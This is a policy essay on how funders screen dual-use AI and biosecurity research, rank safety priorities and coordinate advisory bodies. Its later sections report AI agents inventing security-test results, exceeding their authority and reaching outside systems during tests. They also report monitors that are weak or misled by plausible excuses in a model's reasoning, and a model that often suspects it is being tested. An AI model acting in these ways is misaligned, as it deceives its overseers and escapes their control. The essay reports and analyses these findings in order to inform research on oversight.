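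*The receipts are in*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, reports that companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could work quickly because they were repairing their own code and did not have to coordinate with anyone else. By contrast, open-source maintainers can release a patch, but they do not control the computers that run their software.

### Questions about the tool itself

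Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, sorts tools into offence-biased, neutral and defence-biased. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange argues that neutral tools, which help both sides about equally, aren't good enough in a domain that already favours attackers. A better design method might improve vaccines and pathogens by the same amount, but only pathogens spread by themselves and cost little to produce.

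To judge which group a tool belongs to before anyone has built it, Moulange recommends questions from Jason Matheny, who now heads RAND. Matheny directed IARPA, the research funding agency of the US intelligence services, from 2015 to 2018. Its managers already had to explain what a project would achieve, what it would cost and how they would know if it had worked. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, an interview, Matheny explains that this standard list ignored how adversaries would respond. IARPA therefore added questions, including these:

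- How long would a major rival state need to weaponise the technology after learning about it?
- How long would a terrorist group need, if it had resources like al-Qaeda's in the 2000s?
- If somebody leaked, stole or copied the technology, would its developers regret having created it?
- Could foreign intelligence services misinterpret the programme?
- Can defences be ready before the offensive uses, or at the same time?
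- Could a different design make the technology harder to steal or mass-produce?
- Who could try to defeat it, and whose opinion would carry weight?

Asking about the state and the terrorist group separately helps because some technologies need laboratories, specialists or money that only a state is likely to have. The question about regret helps prevent too much faith in secrecy. Matheny thinks it prudent to assume at least a 10% chance that someone will steal even a highly classified technology. If the chance is exactly 10% and theft would turn the project's benefit into a loss, the project breaks even when the loss is nine times the benefit. Few projects would have a large enough benefit to justify the risk if the loss could be a pandemic.

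For AI tools, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, provide a more detailed set of factors. They regard most advanced AI as neutral in itself, so their factors concern the circumstances that turn it towards harm or protection. Each factor has two parts, which a reviewer can turn into questions:

| Factor | What to ask |
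|---|---|
| Raw capability | How many kinds of task can the system do, and how well does it do the dangerous ones? |
| Access and control | Who can use it and at what cost, and how closely can they direct it? |
| Adaptability | Can users retrain it, or transfer its abilities to another model? |
| Spread and release | Do the developers control distribution, and how easily does it run on other platforms? |
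| Safeguards | Does it refuse harmful requests, and does anyone monitor its use? |
| Social and political setting | How tense are relations between states, and how strong is regulation? |

The factors affect one another. Strict control of access can limit the harm from a very capable system, and a model that anyone can retrain may lose its safeguards. Corsi and colleagues have not yet developed numerical measures for the factors, so a reviewer who added up scores would have to invent the weights. The table is more useful for noticing what a proposal has left out.

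### Tracing an engineered pathogen

Suppose a team wants to build software that helps investigators tell from a pathogen's genetic sequence whether someone engineered it and which laboratory probably did. The attacker would be a state or group thinking of releasing such a pathogen.

Moulange thinks tools for tracing a pathogen to whoever released it strongly favour defenders. They may deter attacks, since people are less likely to release a pathogen if they expect investigators to identify them and governments to punish them. The tools also give little help with making a pathogen, so a rival state or terrorist group would have little to weaponise, and the loss from a theft would be modest.

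Moulange goes further and sees no offensive advantage in such tools, but that depends on who has them. An attacker who could run the software might use it to check whether a pathogen would escape detection, or to make it look like another laboratory's work. That is a reason to give the working version only to investigators. Outside scientists still need enough information to test its accuracy, because courts and governments will not act on a result that nobody can check.

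Deterrence also does little against a group that wants credit for an attack or does not expect to survive it. The project would still pass the screening because it helps defenders against some attackers and gives the other attackers very little help.

### General protein design

A second team proposes an AI model that designs new proteins for any purpose, including vaccines. Proteins that block a disease would help defenders, but Moulange judges it about as easy to design proteins that make a disease worse. Corsi and colleagues similarly argue that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has a narrow purpose but enough depth to allow both new treatments and the design of harmful agents.

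A rival state with good laboratories could probably use such a model about as soon as the team's own colleagues could. A terrorist group would take longer because it would still have to make the protein and turn it into a weapon. That delay comes from the defenders' better access to knowledge and materials, which is their only advantage and may not last.

Protein design is therefore neutral in a domain that favours attackers, and an openly released general model should not count as defensive research. The model may still deserve funding for its value to medicine, but from a health or science budget and with its own review of the risks. A narrower project could count as defensive. For example, the team might work with a company that has agreed to develop a treatment for one dangerous disease, and use the model on a secure server to design it. The team could then publish the treatment without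 releasing the model.

### Automated discovery of software flaws

The third proposal is an AI agent that searches programs for security flaws. Attackers, including states and criminals, could use it unchanged almost immediately. It looks worse than protein design by the test of regret.

But attackers already have similar tools in the open-weight models that the AI Security Institute tested. The important comparison is between how much the new agent would add to attackers' existing capabilities and how much it would add to defenders'. Refusing to fund it would not remove the threat and could leave software maintainers with worse tools than their attackers.

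The verdict then depends mainly on whether the flaws can be fixed. The project should pass if the agent works on a company's own code, writes patches and tests them. It should fail if the agent looks for flaws in industrial controllers that operators rarely update and the team plans to publish a list of them, though it could still pass if the team added a way to protect the controllers without a patch.

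Timing can change the result as much as the design does. In the model with ten flaws, suppose defenders get the agent first and find eight flaws, while attackers find two. If defenders fix all eight, attackers have an average of 0.4 usable flaws left. If attackers get the agent first and find eight, while defenders find and fix two, attackers have an average of 6.4 left, even though the total amount of searching is the same.

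Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why defenders might get a head start. As hardware and algorithms improve, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More people can then afford a capability that only the largest developers used to have. But the same improvements also let the largest developers reach higher performance, so new capabilities usually appear with them first. They can use the time before a capability spreads to build defences, or let others do so.

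In Project Glasswing, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and patch critical flaws before attackers can exploit them, as Fry explains in *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans*. For software outside such a programme, a reviewer can compare defenders' expected head start with the time it takes to install a patch. A four-month lead is valuable to a browser maker but of little use to a plant that updates its systems once a year.

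### What to publish, and when

A project usually produces several results, such as a paper, a program, a trained model, a dataset or a list of flaws. They carry different risks, so the researchers can publish some and hold back others.

Open publication reaches the most defenders, including small organisations that would never join a special access scheme, and it lets outsiders find mistakes. This makes it the natural choice for a tool that helps defenders more than attackers, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want such dual-use technology to spread widely. But open publication is the hardest choice to undo, as with any open-weight model. Corsi and colleagues mention GPT-J, a small, easy-to-run open language model that criminals turned into a tool called WormGPT.

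Delaying publication makes sense if protection against the danger will improve before the release date. Researchers who find a software flaw often tell the maintainer privately first, and by the time they publish, the flaw may be harmless to anyone who has installed the patch. A method for designing dangerous proteins would be just as dangerous a year later unless a treatment or another protection had become available. A team that proposes a delay should therefore explain what will happen during it and what they will do if that takes longer than expected.

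Restricting a tool to vetted users makes sense when a fairly small number of defenders can use it well and wide release would help attackers. Its developers can then watch for misuse and withdraw access. RAND's 2026 roadmap applies this approach to biological tools and data, according to Axios, although some of the same tools contribute to promising medical research. If access is too narrow, however, it leaves out people who could use the tools for defense. Moulange knows many people who work on pandemic preparedness and have had no special access to AI from any major company.

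IARPA weighed the benefits and drawbacks of full secrecy before each programme. Most academics have no security clearance, so a secret project may exclude the people best able to solve the problem. Matheny found that secrecy was sometimes less valuable than expected. But publicity is also risky, because foreign intelligence services may mistake a defensive programme for preparation for an attack.

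### Whether AI favours attackers anyway

Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI often favours attackers, and reject the idea that giving everyone access would mainly strengthen defence. In biology, a cure takes much longer to develop than a new threat. Operators of critical infrastructure have to protect every part of a system that they cannot easily patch, while an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw. AI would let even novices automate the search for such flaws. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American Cold War attempt to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which failed despite heavy investment. They conclude that technology should not spread freely if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

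*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between offense and defense. Attacks might be rare even if they would be easy, because few people want to carry them out or because potential attackers fear retaliation. It therefore objects to the reassurance some people take from history, where such deaths show no clear long-term trend despite great changes in weapons.

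A more convincing reply is that attackers have these advantages today, but research might reduce them. Slow patching, for instance, results from how people build and run infrastructure. Engineers could develop ways to update a system while it runs, or to shield old equipment that nobody can update. Chrome shows that widely used software can be patched quickly. If defenders also get the strongest AI models first, they may approach the point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model where further searching helps them more than it helps attackers.

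This reply is much stronger for software than for biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that even superior models may not be enough to defend against weaker ones. In biology, it supports air disinfection and better detection, which do not depend on winning a race to design a cure, but not the open release of every biological tool in the hope that defenders will make better use of it. For a funder, Hendrycks and colleagues therefore make a good case for caution about what to release, but a weaker one against defensive research.

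### Signs of a bad screening

The most obvious sign of a poor assessment is that the reviewers relied on the project's stated purpose. Moulange complains about papers on biological AI tools that promise faster vaccine development when nobody has checked whether vaccine developers need the tool or could fit it into their work. One remedy is to have someone assess the proposal with its statement of purpose removed. If the description of the tool alone gives no reason to expect defenders to gain more than attackers, the stated purpose should not change the verdict.

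It is also a bad sign if everyone who judged the risks wants the project to go ahead. Matheny says people have little motivation to look for weaknesses in something they have spent time and money building. He would ask people who are not friends of the programme manager to imagine that the project has succeeded and work out how an enemy would respond. The US government already pays independent research centres to test whether its programmes work, but rarely asks them to play the enemy.

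Screening can be too strict as well. Almost any useful security tool has some harmful use, so a ban on all dual-use research would block most automated defence, including tools whose equivalents attackers already have. Reviewers who reject a project should be able to say what it would add to an attacker's existing abilities.

A verdict can also go out of date. The team may decide to release a model it had planned to keep on its own servers. Someone else may release an open-weight model with the same abilities, in which case restricting the tool no longer keeps much from attackers. Operators may install patches more slowly than the proposal assumed. A funder can list such events in the grant agreement and review the project when one happens, as well as at fixed dates.

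## How to rank research priorities

Screening removes projects that would mainly help attackers, but a funder will usually still have more good proposals than it can fund. Before proposals arrive, someone also has to decide which topics to invite. Scientists, governments and research institutes have drawn up lists of priorities by seeking consensus, surveying experts, reviewing the literature, rating threats and applying an institute's own criteria. These methods are used to answer different questions, so a topic can top one list and be missing from another even if the experts behind the two lists agree about it.

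### Agreeing on a list

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began with a conference in April 2025, attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. A committee of eight scientists prepared a draft from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. Participants from universities, companies, governments and civil society commented in person and in writing. The organisers then revised the draft over several rounds, looking for points of broad agreement.

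The result had three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Societal resilience got one paragraph, at the end of the part on control. It called for research on how to protect economic, biological and information security infrastructure, how institutions could adapt, and how organisations should coordinate after an incident.

Casper and colleagues revised the list in 2026 after a second conference and made resilience the fourth part. Much of this part concerns ways to monitor how AI spreads and who uses it, most of which the 2025 edition had already covered under control. The more substantial additions are a discussion of institutions for AI agents, such as reputation systems, and a list of goals for resilience, including preparing for biological, chemical and cyber threats, reporting incidents, teaching people to recognise AI scams,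 and helping institutions recover from disruption. They point out that resilience improves with practice but that there are few chances to practise, so they see handling today's AI-assisted cyberattacks as preparation for worse ones.

Casper and colleagues also sorted the research into seven policy areas. For biological security, for example, they want commercial DNA orders screened worldwide, and for computer security they want critical infrastructure patched faster. A ministry can use these areas to find the topics that concern it, but neither the areas nor the topics within them are ranked. Casper and colleagues report that contributors largely agreed on what belonged on the list, but did not all agree on how to prioritise it. The list is therefore little help to a funder who can afford only three topics.

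Another drawback of seeking agreement is that a topic may be dropped during revisions if half the field considers it vital and the other half considers it hopeless, even though it could be worth pursuing. Both editions also exclude policy research, so they cannot help a funder choose between developing a better test for AI models and studying how to design an incident-reporting law.

### Asking for scores

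A survey can put topics in order. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, report one that they ran for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 topics and refined the list with about 15 experts. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate the topics they knew, and 53 did so. Respondents gave each topic two scores from 1 to 5, according to how strongly they agreed with two statements:

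- **Importance.** Solving the topic's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- **Tractability.** About $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings for importance and tractability to get a "promise" score out of 25. Research on predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with 5.00 for importance, 4.25 for tractability and 21.25 overall. Next came tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), tests for deception and related behaviour (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70), and tests of cyber abilities (19.13). Theoretical work on how models learn ranked near the bottom.

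The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked topic, and if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, its overall score would have been about 18.4, putting it sixth. The result for research on detecting hidden abilities is more reliable, since 16 people rated it and it scored 18.59. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as a rough guide.

Respondents rated whether the reduction in harm would be significant, not how big it would be, so two topics may both get a 5 for importance even if one would prevent ten times as much harm as the other.

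The budget in the second statement also affects the ranking. Respondents rated access control and interface hardening 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Several other kinds of security engineering showed the same pattern, and O'Brien and colleagues think they probably need larger, multi-year programmes. A ministry with $200 million to spend should not copy a ranking made for grants of $10 million.

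Most of the people invited had written papers that O'Brien and colleagues cited as examples of the topics, and respondents chose which fields to rate. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one topic both important and tractable. This may be a weaker signal for funders than O'Brien and colleagues believe, because most people who choose a research field think that it matters and could use more money. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody could check whether respondents favoured their own work. One respondent warned that progress on the highest-rated topic might also advance dual-use capabilities, so topics with high scores still need screening.

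### Looking for gaps in the literature

A literature review depends less on who answers an invitation. Researchers at Lancaster University carried one out for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). They used data-driven methods to find more than 9,100 peer-reviewed sources on AI security published since 2020, identify their themes and measure the gaps. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify 'blind spots' in AI security research* lists five areas that need more work:

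- verifying that the data an AI system uses is authentic and safe
- securing the infrastructure beneath generative and agentic systems
- protecting users who rely on invented or malicious output, and protecting systems from their users
- finding out how third parties developed and trained the models that others use
- disposing of AI systems safely at the end of their lives

The team also found significant gaps in research on securing AI agents, and expects more work on them as agents spread.

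A gap in the literature is not necessarily a priority. There may be few papers on the disposal of AI models because researchers have overlooked a danger, because the danger is small, or because engineers already know what to do. Finding out which requires estimating the harm that could result, for instance if a thief extracted private data from a discarded model.

Whether a topic counts as a gap also depends on which sources the reviewers accept. Peer review takes time, and AI companies often publish security work without it, so a review limited to peer-reviewed papers can make a busy field look empty. Other reviews for the UK government used different rules. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* covered standards and regulations as well as research, and its team selected just over 415 of about 18,000 publications for close analysis. For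 DCMS's *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI*, the University of Greenwich screened 14,561 academic records, found that only 43 met its criteria, and added material from outside academic journals, such as industry guidance. The three reviews had different subjects, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but funders should read a review's selection rules before its conclusions.

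### Starting from the threats

Another approach is to rate the dangers before looking for research. In 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors asked 64 experts to assess five threats from general-purpose AI. The experts came from universities, law firms and AI labs, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). The charity borrowed its method from the UK's national risk assessment, which governments can use to compare very different dangers on the same scale.

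Each expert judged how likely a threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm (about nine deaths or A$20 million of damage) in Australia within five years, how severe the harm would be if it occurred, and whether the government was doing enough. The table shows the share of experts who held each view, from Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025). "Likely" means a chance of at least 55%, and "significant" means at least 41 deaths or A$200 million of damage.

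| Threat | Moderate or worse harm is likely | Harm would be significant or worse | Government measures are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent fails at its task, for example by inventing the results of a security test | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| An agent exceeds its authority, for example by breaking into a database | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and misuses it | 52% | 67% | 86% |
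| AI gives people access to dangerous capabilities, such as making weapons | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| An AI system escapes human control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

Experts rated failures by AI agents as the most likely threat, but more of them expected severe consequences from threats involving weapons or loss of control. Their top priority overall was access to dangerous capabilities. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) puts its likelihood at 40% to 50% and the damage at A$2 billion to A$20 billion a year. They rated loss of control only 10% to 20% likely, but the median expert expected it to be "catastrophic", with more than 1,000 deaths or over A$20 billion of damage. That makes it comparable to a pandemic on the UK's scale.

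Multiplying the middle of each likelihood range by the damage gives a rough estimate of expected damage and shows how uncertain the ranking is. For dangerous capabilities, a 45% chance of A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage gives A$0.9 billion to A$9 billion. For loss of control, a 15% chance of A$20 billion gives A$3 billion, but the true figure could be far higher because the top category has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would count the same as one that killed two million. The threats also overlap, since someone could use an open-weight model to make a weapon, and a government therefore could not simply add up the expected damage.

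The biggest threat does not always deserve the most research money. Loss of control could be the worst danger on the list and still have few good research projects, while a lesser danger might have a cheap remedy. Good Ancestors, the charity that defined the threats the experts rated, also campaigns for an Australian AI Act and a national AI safety institute. It has published its definitions and scenarios so that agencies can repeat the exercise. Its campaigning does not invalidate the experts' ratings, but a ministry that repeats the exercise should let people with different views help define the threats.

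### Choosing work that suits one institute

An organisation that does its own research also has to consider what it can do better than others. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, the institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, for risks that the most advanced AI particularly worsens, and for solutions that a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver. The institute's teams choose the topics, with advice from security agencies and other parts of government.

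This has led to six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and the influence of AI on people. Other teams work on solutions, mainly safeguards, alignment and ways to control a system that might be misaligned. The work on resilience was new in 2025. It starts by collecting data on how businesses and individuals use AI, to see whether risks such as overreliance are growing, and moves on to remedies once the evidence is clearer.

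The agenda does not give the weight of each consideration and omits details of the work on dual-use science, so readers cannot tell why AISI chose one topic over another. AISI may also have left out topics it considers important because a university or company is better placed to study them. Other funders can use the same three questions but should expect different answers. For example, a small university laboratory might lack the access to unreleased models that some of AISI's work requires.

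### Research on models and protection of society

All five exercises cover AI agents, and tests for dangerous capabilities feature prominently in the Singapore Consensus, the IAPS survey and AISI's agenda. This agreement is reassuring, but the lists are not independent. Song and colleagues drew on AISI's agenda and on a 2024 review of research problems by Anwar and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues took most of their initial topics from the same review. A topic missing from that review could easily be missing from both exercises too.

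The lists differ most in how much attention they give to protecting society rather than improving AI models:

| List | Place of societal protection |
|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | One paragraph in the part on control |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | One of four parts, including monitoring methods from the old part on control |
| IAPS survey | Outside the scope, which covered models and their immediate surroundings |
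| Lancaster review | Little, since the subject was the security of AI systems |
| Australian assessment | Harm to society is the measure, but the experts did not compare remedies |
| AISI agenda | One of six risk areas, with some work on hardening systems under cyber misuse |

Much of the difference comes from the organisers' decisions about scope, which they made before anyone gave an opinion. The IAPS survey did not ask its experts about air disinfection or backup systems for hospitals, so the absence of these projects from its results does not mean the experts found them less promising than tests of AI models. None of the five exercises directly compares the two kinds of project. A funder who wants to divide a budget between them needs a new exercise that covers both and includes people who understand hospitals and public health as well as AI specialists.

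Research priorities may also vary by country, which is one reason to use indicators like those of Gandhi and colleagues. The same model could do more damage in a country where hospitals have no offline records than in one where hospitals keep them. The first country might gain more from a better backup system than from another test of the model, and a priority list copied from abroad would not show this.

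### Comparing projects by value for money

A simple way to compare very different projects is to multiply the chance that each one averts some harm by the size of that harm, then divide by the project's cost. The chance has to account for whether anyone will use the results, because a published method averts no harm unless someone applies it.

In a hypothetical comparison, Project A costs £10 million and has a 50% chance of averting £100 million of harm. Its expected benefit is £50 million, or £5 per pound spent. Project B costs £2 million and has a 10% chance of averting £200 million of harm. Its expected benefit is £20 million, or £10 per pound spent, so B looks twice as good on this measure.

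But if there is a 60% chance that someone else would pay for B anyway, the grant makes a difference only in the other 40% of cases. B's expected counterfactual benefit then falls to £8 million, or £4 per pound, so A ranks higher.

| | Project A | Project B | Project B, if 60% likely to get other funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £10m | £2m | £2m |
| Chance of averting the harm | 50% | 10% | 10% |
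| Harm averted if it works | £100m | £200m | £200m |
| Expected benefit of the grant | £50m | £20m | £8m |
| Benefit per pound | 5 | 10 | 4 |

A ranks above B once the chance of other funding for B passes 50%. The chance of other funding for A also needs checking, since even a 20% chance would reduce A's return to 4.

B's return also depends on what the other funder would do with its £2 million if B no longer needed it. The funder may spend the money on another useful project. Suppose that project returns £2 per pound. The 60% chance of freeing the money then adds £1.20 to B's return per pound, raising it to £5.20, slightly above A's. Asking likely funders what they intend to support, and what they would do with the money otherwise, takes very little effort and could show which project ranks higher.

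Ranking projects by return per pound can mislead when they are large compared with the budget. Suppose a funder has exactly £10 million and nobody else would fund either project. Project A costs the full £10 million and is expected to avert £50 million of harm. Project B costs £2 million and is expected to avert £20 million, so its return per pound is higher, but choosing it leaves too little to fund A. Choosing B makes sense only if the remaining £8 million can avert at least £30 million of harm elsewhere, or £3.75 per pound spent. With £12 million, the funder could pay for both and would not need to rank them.

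The least certain estimate is probably B's 10% chance of success. Few experts could reliably distinguish 10% from 5%, but the lower figure would halve B's return, making it equal to A's before accounting for other funding. When a plausible change in one estimate reverses the ranking, a funder can pay for a small first stage of the uncertain project and use the results to decide whether to fund the rest.

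The five methods can supply some of the numbers. A threat assessment gives a rough idea of the size of the harm, and a literature review can show whether others are already working on the problem. A survey can help estimate how likely the research is to succeed. None of these methods shows how a successful result would avert the harm, so someone still has to work that out.

### Common errors

Many priority-setting exercises rely too heavily on people who would receive the money. Only one respondent to the IAPS survey worked mainly for a government, and the contributors to both editions of the Singapore Consensus include many researchers from AI companies and safety organisations. Such researchers should be included because they know best which problems they could solve, but they are less able to judge which solutions a water company or a hospital needs. A better survey would ask researchers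 about tractability and the people who run those services about importance. It could also have researchers rate fields other than their own, and ask everyone what they would cut to pay for their first choice.

Once a list of research priorities attracts money, researchers have a reason to describe their existing work in its terms. Casper and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", which means justifying research on safety grounds when it brings no net safety benefit. They give the example of methods for overseeing AI systems that are too capable for people to supervise directly. Developers could also use these methods to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

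Funders can also mistake published papers for progress, especially when they rely on literature reviews. If a government paid for 200 papers on the safe disposal of AI systems, the gap might appear closed in the next review even if no company had changed how it disposed of its systems. Funders should therefore define each priority by the change they want, such as fewer discarded systems that still contain private data. Where good methods exist but few people use them, as Casper and colleagues found for many recent incidents, the priority may be adoption rather than more research.

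Lists also become outdated as AI capabilities change. O'Brien and colleagues published two months after the survey closed and noted that models trained to reason at length had already raised new problems. The Australian experts gave their five-year estimates in 2025, before the large jumps in cyber ability that AISI measured in April 2026. Even the revised Singapore Consensus came from a meeting in May 2026, before the incidents that summer in which models reached outside systems during security tests.

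Revising the ranking every year would account for some of these changes, and an unexpected jump in a model's abilities should prompt an earlier revision. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a survey that stays open so that its results can be updated as events unfold. But a team that has to change direction every few months may never finish anything. A funder can apply each new ranking mainly to new grants and keep some money in reserve for topics that suddenly become urgent.

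## What advisory bodies and think tanks can coordinate

A ranking helps one funder, but several funders who follow the same ranking without coordinating can waste money. Suppose three funders have £10 million each, and three projects each need £10 million. Everyone agrees that the projects would avert £50 million, £40 million and £30 million of harm. If all three funders back the best project, they spend £30 million to avert £50 million of harm, because the project needed only £10 million. If each backs a different project, the same money averts £120 million of harm.

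An adviser with no money could solve this by asking each funder what it plans and telling the others. Information alone would not help the eight firms that could share a security tool, since each would still do better by letting the others pay. Someone has to provide the money or make the firms contribute. Before setting up an advisory body, a government should find out whether defenders lack information or lack a reason to act.

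### What coordination takes

To coordinate, people need to work from the same facts about the risk and consider the same possibilities, though they can disagree about probabilities. In July 2026, for example, the UK's Government Office for Science set out five ways AI might develop so that departments could test their policies against the same futures, as Aldane describes in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. A small advisory body can do this kind of work well if it has access to the evidence.

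Agencies also need a division of labour. The UK's AI minister described one in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament about incidents that summer in which AI agents reached outside systems. AISI provides evidence and technical expertise. The NCSC writes guidance on running agents securely and leads work on Cyber Shield. Ministers consider whether to change the official security framework or a forthcoming code of practice. An outside adviser can suggest such a split, but budgets and legal powers tend to determine what each agency does.

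Conflicts are harder for an adviser to deal with. A health ministry may want hospitals to use an AI agent that a security agency considers unsafe. An adviser can find out which facts they disagree about and propose a compromise, but only someone senior to both can decide.

Finally, someone must be required to respond to the advice. Britain's Climate Change Committee runs no energy programme, but the government must by law respond to its annual progress report. Ministers can reject the advice if they publicly explain why. US law similarly gives the president or a delegate a year after a presidential advisory committee's public report to tell Congress what the government will do about the recommendations, or why it will do nothing. Advisers cannot impose this duty, so a government has to create it, which it can do at almost no cost.

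### Four designs

A standing council gives ministers a regular group of outsiders to consult. The UK set up its AI Council in 2019 with members from companies, universities and public bodies. In January 2021 the council published a roadmap that called for a national AI strategy, and the government published one that September. The council had no research budget and no power over departments, so its influence depended on ministers' interest. The government closed it in 2023 while building its own team to study frontier models. That team became AISI.

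The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) covers all of science, so AI competes for its time with subjects such as energy and medicine. Each president appoints new members, which makes the president more likely to listen, but the council's view of AI risk can change completely after an election.

A committee attached to one laboratory has a narrower view than an outside council but knows far more detail. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of company directors and can delay the release of a model. The company also has a Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff who make recommendations to management, and a Mission Advisory Council. These bodies can learn about unreleased models that no outside council would see, but they depend on staff to tell them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, appealed to all three bodies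 after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts in ways that had recently been normal. This is one side of an employment dispute, but any such committee could have the power to stop a release and never hear the reason for using it. A confidential line to the committee would help, as would technical staff whom management cannot dismiss. A university or government laboratory could have a similar committee of outside scientists check which projects it accepts and what it publishes.

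An international panel mainly provides a shared account of the evidence on AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and independent experts write it. More than 30 governments and international organisations nominate the panel that comments on drafts. No single government or company controls the conclusions, so officials in one country can cite them without seeming to adopt a rival's position. But the writers rely on published evidence, which can be months behind what companies know. The 2026 edition also came out in February, before the jump in AI systems' cyber abilities that spring and the incidents that summer. The writers had issued two shorter updates in late 2025 to address such delays.

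| Body | Members | Reports to | Access to secrets | Research budget | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Council | Outside experts | Ministers | No routine access | None | 2019 to 2023 |
| PCAST | Mostly outside experts | The president | Only with security clearance | None | Two years at a time unless renewed |
| UK Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | A chair and a minister, with officials | Prime minister, AI minister and Cabinet Secretary | Possible for cleared staff | None announced | No end date announced |
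| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Company directors | The board | The company's secrets, not the state's | None of its own | As long as the board keeps it |
| *International AI Safety Report* panel | Nominees of governments and international organisations | The report's chair and writers | None | None | Renewed with each edition |

### The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce

The UK announced its AI Taskforce in July 2026, the month Andy Burnham became prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives it the job of transforming public services and unlocking growth, and it also leads AI adoption in public bodies. Patrick Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to Burnham, so he can raise urgent problems with the prime minister quickly. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and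 attends Cabinet. The Taskforce as a whole reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and most senior civil servant. If Vallance and Narayan disagree, officials have two people to follow, and only Burnham can settle the matter.

The government's model was the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which Vallance helped to set up and the investor Kate Bingham chaired. It had one aim, a large budget and an obvious measure of success, and it ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. The AI Taskforce has the same direct line to the prime minister, but the announcement mentions no budget or end date. Its aims can also conflict. A hospital that adopts an AI agent may count as a success for public services even if the agent makes the hospital easier to attack.

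The Taskforce may have a part in wider work on resilience, since its stated purpose is to direct and implement the government's whole AI strategy, and AISI has moved into the same office at the centre of government. Yet Narayan, who leads the Taskforce, did not mention it in the September statement on the response to the summer's incidents. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which sets out Burnham's plans for AI risks in November, does not mention it either. Instead, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, to deal with both the opportunities and the dangers.

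Anyone seeking a decision about defensive research has more reason to approach that committee than the Taskforce, because a cabinet committee's decisions bind all departments and can settle disputes between them. The Taskforce is still worth influencing because it leads AI adoption and can ask for security tests before a department buys a system.

Housing AISI with the Taskforce has a similar advantage, because AISI can warn the people planning to use AI before they commit themselves. It also puts the institute close to colleagues who might prefer milder warnings, so a right to publish its findings without their approval would protect it.

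### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, used this access most prominently in a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that AI companies are "now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this speeds up development. Self reports in *Burnham* (2026) that they believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". Faisal reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) that they also knew of no method that makes a model consistently behave as its developers intend.

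Much of their evidence about speed came from inside the companies. At the start of 2026, the average OpenAI researcher directed half a working day of agents' work for each day of their own, and that has since risen to almost six days, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter. Agents complete nearly half of their research tasks, each several hours long, without human help. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated from internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

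Other evidence concerned oversight. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people read around 50 of them, or 0.05%. AISI also tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could check another model's behaviour. It missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, possibly because the reasoning contained plausible excuses. Companies therefore can't assume that a more capable model with more to read will be a better monitor, which is a strong argument for research on oversight. GPT-6.2 Astra also suspected that it was being tested in 85% of test runs.

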